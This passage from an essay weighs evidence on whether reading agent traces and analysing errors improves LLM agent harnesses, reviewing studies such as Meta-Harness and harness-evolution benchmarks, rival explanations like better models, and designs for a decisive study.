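In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which introduced the MAST categories, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) repaired two systems whose failures they had studied. In AG2, a framework for conversations between agents, better prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Rearranging the agents instead raised it only to 85.50%, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.4). In ChatDev, where agents act as the staff of a software company, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%.

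The ChatDev gain is from 8 successful programs out of 32 to 13. Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of 0.29. A paired test would be more sensitive because both versions attempted the same tasks, but even if the new version succeeded on all eight tasks that the old one did, McNemar's test would give 0.06. The comparison is also only with the unrepaired system, so it can't rule out that an experienced developer who had never seen the failure categories might have written equally good prompts.

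The most direct test of whether traces help comes from automatic harness design. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve the harness around a fixed language model. In each round, the agent studied earlier versions, suggested why they had failed and wrote new ones, which the system then tested. In one experiment, they varied what the coding agent could see as it improved harnesses for text classification, such as predicting a disease from its symptoms or a criminal charge from the facts of a case.

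| Information about earlier versions | Median accuracy of new harnesses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With full traces, the typical new harness was better than the best one from either other condition. The summaries added almost nothing to the scores. A short summary may leave out the detail that explains a failure, as a note reading "bad answer" would in the shop's spreadsheet. In Lee and colleagues' most demanding experiment, the coding agent read a median of 82 files per round.

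The result is stronger evidence for reading traces than any case report, because the conditions differed only in the information available. But these accuracies appear to come from the examples the coding agent used during its search, and a harness can score well on those by fitting their quirks. On separate test examples, the harness Lee and colleagues selected reached 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human design. They don't give a similar test score for the searches without traces. The coding agent also didn't label or count failures, so the experiment tests the reading part of error analysis but not the sorting.

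Lee and colleagues also searched for a better harness for TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, their new harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for one of the strong harnesses they had started from. In this experiment they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. They justify this by saying that the set is small and other developers do the same, and they checked the code for leaked task details. Even so, the 1.7-point gain could disappear on new tasks.

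### A result of zero on new tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility with another automatic system on a corrected version of the benchmark. The system's debugging agent read the traces, looked for the root cause of each failure and wrote a report, with the original traces still available to check. The system used 45 tasks to revise the harness and 10 more to choose the best version. On the remaining 34 tasks, the average success rate across three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

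The test had 34 tasks, each worth about three points, so it could have missed a modest gain. It still shows that a system can read traces, diagnose failures and revise the harness without making the agent noticeably more reliable.

Wang and colleagues also compared harness revision with simpler uses of the same computing budget, this time on the tasks the system had worked on. Each method got five attempts or rounds per task.

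| Method | Average success without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, keeping the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Revising the harness over five rounds | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Repeated attempts did better in both cases. The 82.0% depends on tests that identify a successful attempt, which a programmer may have but the refund agent doesn't. For an agent that gets one chance, the 69.7% is more relevant, and it is only two points above the original harness's score.

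Wang and colleagues suggest that a better harness could do little to improve results on the benchmark. A model with a command line and a short prompt could already solve most of the solvable tasks, and the remaining failures may have come from the model's reasoning. They then tried long games with unfamiliar rules, where an agent could revise its own memory, tools and instructions as it played. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 with these revisions and 43.3 when it could revise only its play. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, including one that compared successive screens. On five other games and simulations, the gains were smaller, at 6.4 points for Opus and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

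In the games, the agent revised its harness for the same game it was playing, so these gains don't show that the changes would help elsewhere. They do fit a simple explanation of the mixed results, which is that diagnosing failures helps most when many of them come from something a developer can change, such as missing information or a missing tool. That seems true of the shop's sample of 30 failures. Diagnosis may help less with a mature coding agent whose remaining failures come from hard problems.

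### Better models as a rival explanation

Ng claimed that disciplined evals and error analysis best predict a team's progress. Agents have improved rapidly since then, but better models could account for most of the improvement. Lee and colleagues collected TerminalBench-2 scores that allow a rough check of this, because several harnesses ran with both a small and a large Claude model.

| Harness | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gain from the larger model |
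|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.5% | 58.0% | 30.5 points |
| Terminus 2 | 28.3% | 62.9% | 34.6 points |
| Terminus-KIRA | 33.7% | 74.7% | 41.0 points |
| Found by Meta-Harness | 37.6% | 76.4% | 38.8 points |

Changing the model added between 30 and 41 points. Switching from the weakest harness in the table to the strongest added about 10 points with Haiku and 18 with Opus. Most of these scores come from a public leaderboard whose entrants tuned their harnesses for the benchmark. The figures are therefore only a guide, but the model clearly mattered more than the harness on these tasks.

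Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, made a more controlled comparison. They ran Meta-Harness again with a newer coding agent, based on Claude Opus 5, and compared using the harnesses it found with using a larger model or more reasoning effort. On the legal classification task, the improved harness raised a small model's accuracy by 25 points, putting it 16 points above a model several times larger. On the chemistry task, the larger model did better.

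The stronger model had a more consistent advantage on difficult tasks. Kim and colleagues had each system answer research questions 128 times. The larger model found the right answer at least once for 78% of the hard questions. The smaller model did so for 71% with its original harness and 73% with a harness from a search focused on hard questions. That search had raised the smaller model's success rate on a single attempt to 59.3%, almost equal to the larger model's 59.5%. The better harness therefore mostly helped the smaller model succeed more often on questions it could already answer sometimes.

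That would be valuable for the refund agent, which gets one attempt per customer. Kim and colleagues also found cases where a harness let a model solve tasks it had not solved before. When asked who produced the film *Blow Out*, the small model with its original harness searched for the same question twice and never found the relevant page in 128 attempts. The improved harness added an instruction to search for the name the model had just learned, and the model then answered correctly 122 times.

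The improved harness didn't always transfer. Kim and colleagues tried it on three new classification tasks, and with 64 attempts per item it solved 6 to 11 percentage points fewer items than a simple harness. They traced one problem to the harness's code. Because the legal task allows several charges per case, the code had come to permit several labels whenever a task had many short ones, so it let the model give two labels in a banking task that required one.

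Ng's claim is about why some teams progress faster than others. Better models explain this less well than the benchmark scores suggest, because competing teams can usually use the same ones. A new model may raise all their agents' scores by 20 points without changing the gap between them. Models could still explain the gap if some teams adopt new ones months earlier or can afford more expensive ones. But reliable evals make an early switch safer, so the discipline Ng describes may account for part of the gain from a better model.

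### Expert daily use

Some developers argue that formal evals and error analysis are unnecessary if skilled people use the product every day, and the example they most often cite is Claude Code. Anthropic's guide to evals says that the product began with fast iteration on feedback from employees and outside users. The team added evals later, first for narrow areas such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering.

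The example counts against a strong version of Ng's claim, because a very successful agent made its early progress without a formal process. But its developers had the unusual advantage of being programmers building a tool for programmers. They had a reason to look at what it had done, and they could see at once when it had edited the wrong file. The shop's developers don't regularly use its refund agent as customers. If that agent applies the wrong return period, it produces a polite and plausible refusal, and only someone who knows the policy and looks at the order would notice the mistake.

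Daily use also overlaps with error analysis. At LangChain, according to Trivedy, employees who use the company's agent report its errors in the team chat with a link to the trace, and the team turns some of those errors into tests. The trace helps a developer find the cause. But daily use doesn't show how often each failure occurs, and the errors that irritate employees may not be the ones customers encounter most. Anthropic added evals, which suggests that informal feedback eventually became insufficient, though the company publishes a guide to evals and so has some interest in telling the story that way.

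### Able teams

Capable teams may both analyse errors and build good agents, without the analysis making the agents better. This is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The invented figures below describe 100 teams. Experienced teams improve quickly 80% of the time and new teams 40% of the time, whether or not they analyse errors.

| Invented teams | Analyse errors | Of these, improve quickly | Don't analyse errors | Of these, improve quickly |
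|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| New | 10 | 4 (40%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| All | 50 | 36 (72%) | 50 | 24 (48%) |

Error analysis has no effect in this example, yet the teams that practise it are 24 percentage points more likely to improve quickly. A consultant who visited all 100 teams could honestly report a strong pattern. Most experienced teams analyse errors and most new ones don't, so the comparison is largely between experienced and inexperienced teams.

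In this example, error analysis is a predictor of progress, as Ng called it, and someone choosing which team to hire could use it as a sign. Experience would be a better predictor, because it separates the teams by 40 points. A new team in the example that took up error analysis to catch up would gain nothing. In practice, error analysis probably has some effect, because Lee and colleagues held the model, the task and the coding agent constant in their experiments with traces and still found a large difference. Those experiments don't show how much of the difference between human teams comes from error analysis.

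### A study that could decide

Testing Ng's prediction requires a different study from testing the advice that people draw from it. To test the prediction, researchers could follow 100 teams from the start of similar projects. In the first month, an assessor would rate how regularly each team reads traces and runs evals, and record its experience, budget, choice of model and number of expert users. Three months later, the researchers would run every agent on hidden tasks and see which of these measures best predicted improvement. The assessor must rate the teams before anyone knows the results, because a team that has succeeded tends to look disciplined in hindsight.

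To test the advice, researchers would have to assign teams at random to three groups. Every team would get the same faulty agent, model, spending limit and number of working hours. The first group would see only eval scores. The second would also get full traces, with no instructions for using them. The third would get the traces and training in taking notes, defining categories and counting failures. Comparing the first two groups would measure the value of the traces, and comparing the last two would measure what sorting and counting add. No experiment described here separates those effects.

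The groups would need to be fairly large. If the improvement varies between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the same formula as for comparing two versions of an agent gives about 36 teams per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. That is 108 teams across three groups, and detecting a difference of five points would take more than 420 in total. The researchers could also give every team a better model halfway through. The advocates of better models would have a strong case if the third group's advantage then vanished, but not if it persisted.

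Few organizations can pay 108 teams to repair the same agent, but coding agents can do the same work for much less. Researchers could repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison using several current models as developers, add a condition in which the coding agent must label and count failures before changing anything, and score every result on new tasks. They should also include a condition that spends the same budget on repeated attempts or random changes, as Wang and colleagues did. The results would apply most directly to automated developers, because a coding agent can read 82 files in each round, while a person who reads far fewer may gain more from a good set of categories.
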